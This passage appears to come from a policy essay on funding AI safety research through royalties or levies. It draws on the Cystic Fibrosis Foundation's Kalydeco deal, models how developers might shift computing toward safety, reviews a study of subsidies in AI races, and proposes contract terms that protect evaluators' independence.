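Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* reports that Kalydeco cost about $300,000 a year, and up to $373,000 for some patients, when the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation sold its royalties in 2014. The medical charity Reverse Rett puts the foundation's royalty at roughly 10 percent. At that rate, the foundation earned $30,000 a year from each patient on a $300,000 treatment, and would have earned $10,000 less if Vertex had cut the price to $200,000.

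Paul Quinton, a cystic fibrosis researcher who has the disease, said he wanted the foundation to do more to lower the price and that he worried about the appearance of a conflict. A year earlier, three doctors had pointed out in a medical journal that patients had raised money for the early research and volunteered for the trials. Those patients, usually through their insurers, now faced what the doctors called "an exorbitant price".

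The foundation also had influence over how doctors used the drug. Knight Science Journalism, summarising another journalist's investigation, reported that three of the ten people who wrote new treatment guidelines were foundation employees. Their employer stood to gain if doctors prescribed more of the drug, though their advice may still have been sound.

Robert Beall, the foundation's president, told WHYY that he was also concerned about the cost but the foundation had no say in it. He argued that the money would go back to patients and that the only real conflict would have been failing to make such investments. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) said it would use the proceeds to expand research, care and patient programmes. The sale also ended most of its financial interest in future prices, though it kept a share of the royalties on very high sales until 2020.

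Fierce Biotech's *Is the CF Foundation's $3.3B royalty windfall good or bad for patients?* reported that some critics thought the foundation should have used its leverage to get a lower price instead of selling its royalty. By then it probably had little leverage. If it had given up a 10 percent royalty, Vertex could have lowered the price from $300,000 to $270,000 and kept the same amount per patient. The foundation could have asked for a price cap years earlier, when Vertex still needed its money, although Vertex might have refused or wanted more funding in return. Funders of AI safety research should likewise settle the terms on publication and access to models before they provide any money.

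Other charities have avoided this conflict by limiting their ties to industry. A research consultant for the British Heart Foundation said the charity was wary of working directly with industry because the public trusts it for health information, according to Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion*. But a charity that limits these ties may miss the chance to speed up a treatment and share in its sales.

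An AI safety institute with a royalty could face a worse conflict of interest than the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did. The foundation and Vertex both wanted a drug that worked, and regulators decided whether it was safe enough to sell. A safety institute might have to conclude that a product should not be sold at all, perhaps with no regulator to check its judgement. But the foundation's royalty of about 10 percent was 500 times the rate in the AI example, so the institute would have much less at stake per dollar of sales.

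### Cuts to developers' own safety work

A developer that pays outside researchers could claim it has done its share and then shrink its own safety teams. Even a small cut could cancel the payment's benefit. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter.

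Suppose that week was typical and that research used all of the 73 percent of computing that didn't serve paying customers. Safety work would then have used about $244 million of computing in the quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. Cutting it by 1 percent would save roughly $10 million, as much as the 0.02 percent royalty costs in its first year. Some of the 73 percent went to free users and internal tasks, so the real safety budget is probably smaller, but cutting it by a few percent would still save more than the royalty costs.

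Outside research can also increase a developer's own safety work, because an institute that finds a serious flaw gives the developer something to fix. It is hard to know which effect would be larger while developers keep their safety budgets private.

Gan's model compares sources of extra computing for safety research. The developer starts with 50 percent of its computing in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. If it takes the extra computing from customers, they get less service, but new models arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous stage but also makes each stage last longer.

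Gan compares taking a little more computing from capability research with taking it from customers, once safety has 14.8 percent of computing. Taking it from capability research reduces the total danger by 25 percent more, but makes customers wait longer for the finished system. How much customers lose depends on whether they can use the computing that becomes free when capability research ends.

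| Computing freed at the end | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers give up computing | The same, if capability research does | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all of it | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The answer also depends on the share of computing that capability research already has. If that share is above 64 percent, slowing the research is cheaper even if customers can use all the freed computing. Gan therefore concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the company should take extra computing for safety from capability research. This conclusion is uncertain because the company's research share might be below 64 percent excluding free users and internal tasks.

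Doing more safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the chance starts lower. The extra research uses only computing that would otherwise serve customers, and the lost service stays within a modest limit. In the 75 percent case, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 additional percentage point.

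A long-term contract would have to set a share for safety before anyone knew how well the research would work. Gan tested this under 13 sets of assumptions, with a modest limit on lost service. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capability, a fixed share chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best share tested. In the other three, it could be 5.9 points worse. Safety work that also improves capability reduces service to customers less than expected, so a regulator who had known this would have required more of it.

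A contract could set a minimum share early and raise it if the research turns out to have commercial value, as research on human feedback did. But a commitment that costs little may not be enough. In one of Gan's cases, where the danger continues after capability research ends, the chosen share leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

The model concerns computing power and has no prices or revenue, and its single developer follows the regulator's plan. A real developer that owed a $10 million royalty could take the money from marketing, capability research or its own safety team. Anthropic says it plans and assesses its computing as a single pool, not by individual workload, so it may not yet keep the records an auditor would need to check what share goes to safety.

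### When subsidising a cautious developer backfires

A donor might offer cheap financing only to developers that take safety seriously. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied a similar idea, in which some developers can buy computing more cheaply than others.

In their model, each developer divides its computing between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, but can also make its system harder to keep safe. If a developer doubles its computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by:

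2^(α − θ × β)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder better performance makes safety. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 0.84. Odds of 4 to 1 would fall to about 3.4 to 1, a drop in probability from 80 to 77 percent. If θ is 0.5 instead, the multiplier is 1.19 and the probability rises to 83 percent. For identical developers, cheaper computing therefore improves safety only if safety research can keep up with performance.

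Subsidising one developer's computing also affects its rivals. If a cautious developer gets ahead, a less cautious rival may cut safety to catch up, and the cautious developer may be unable to offset the added risk. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. Most of their examples involve a 50 percent discount on computing, so even a large subsidy can increase the risk.

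A very large subsidy works better because, once rivals have no realistic chance of winning, the subsidised developer can spend heavily on safety with little risk of losing. Such a subsidy would also leave one company in control of the technology, a danger the model does not include.

A moderate subsidy to the more cautious developer can also help if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the developer is instead cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising its rival is often better, because the cautious developer won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

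Jensen and colleagues reached these results by calculating many examples and did not prove that the results always hold. In their model, developers can't leave the race, and the prize doesn't depend on how good the winning system is.

Advancing $100 million to a developer for safety research is risky if the developer can then move its own money into capability research. Paying an independent institute avoids most of this problem, because the money doesn't buy computing power for any developer. A profit pledge affects the race differently, by reducing the value of winning, as in the model by Bova and colleagues.

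### Contract terms that protect independence

Each of the following terms reduces at least one of these conflicts.

| Term | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers pay into one fund | No single developer can cut off an evaluator that criticises it | All of them may dislike research that threatens the whole industry |
| An independent body chooses the projects | Researchers have less reason to please developers or choose profitable topics | Developers still control access to their models, and financiers still gain from sales |
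| Payments don't depend on one developer's sales | Nobody earns more because a particular product sells well | The developer still has to survive long enough to pay |
| The financier's return has a cap | The financier gains less from rapid growth | It still prefers early sales |
| Evaluators have the right to publish | Developers can't hide bad results | Evaluators can still choose easy tests or soften their wording |

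An evaluator with a $20 million budget from one developer could lose all of it by publishing a damaging report. If five developers contributed equally to a fund instead and one left, the evaluator would lose $4 million. Siena and colleagues found that trials with mixed funding favoured the sponsor less often, which weakly suggests that the fund should also include money from outside the industry. Outside money would matter most for research that every developer disliked.

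The body that chooses the projects should also be able to guarantee access to models. Otherwise a developer could favour friendly evaluators by giving them early access instead of money.

The two main ways to separate payments from one developer's sales are to fix the amounts and dates in advance or to base payments on the whole industry's revenue. Fixed payments do more to protect independence, because with an industry-wide royalty everyone involved still gains when people buy more AI. But fixed payments are harder on a developer whose sales collapse.

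A contract could also compensate the financier for safety delays. In the example where revenue stalls for a year, raising the cap from $200 million to about $224 million would restore the financier's annual return to 14.6 percent. The developer would owe about $24 million more because it had delayed for safety. That is little for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would still be a slight incentive not to delay. A philanthropic financier could avoid creating this incentive by accepting the lower return.

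The right to publish has the best supporting evidence, because selective publication explained most of the bias that Oostrom found. Evaluators should register their tests before seeing a model's results, and the developer should have a fixed period to comment but no veto. If the details would help attackers, the evaluator could publish its overall conclusion and give the full report to a government institute.

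None of these terms would stop a developer from cutting its own safety work. Preventing such cuts requires a separate minimum for internal safety spending and an auditor who can check it. Payment for passing a test would not prevent them either, and researchers might game the test.

Strong safeguards make a voluntary deal less attractive to developers, because a developer that can't choose the projects or delay a critical report gets little in return for its royalty. The safeguards would therefore be easier to secure through a levy, or an agreement that covers all the main developers, than through a private contract with one.
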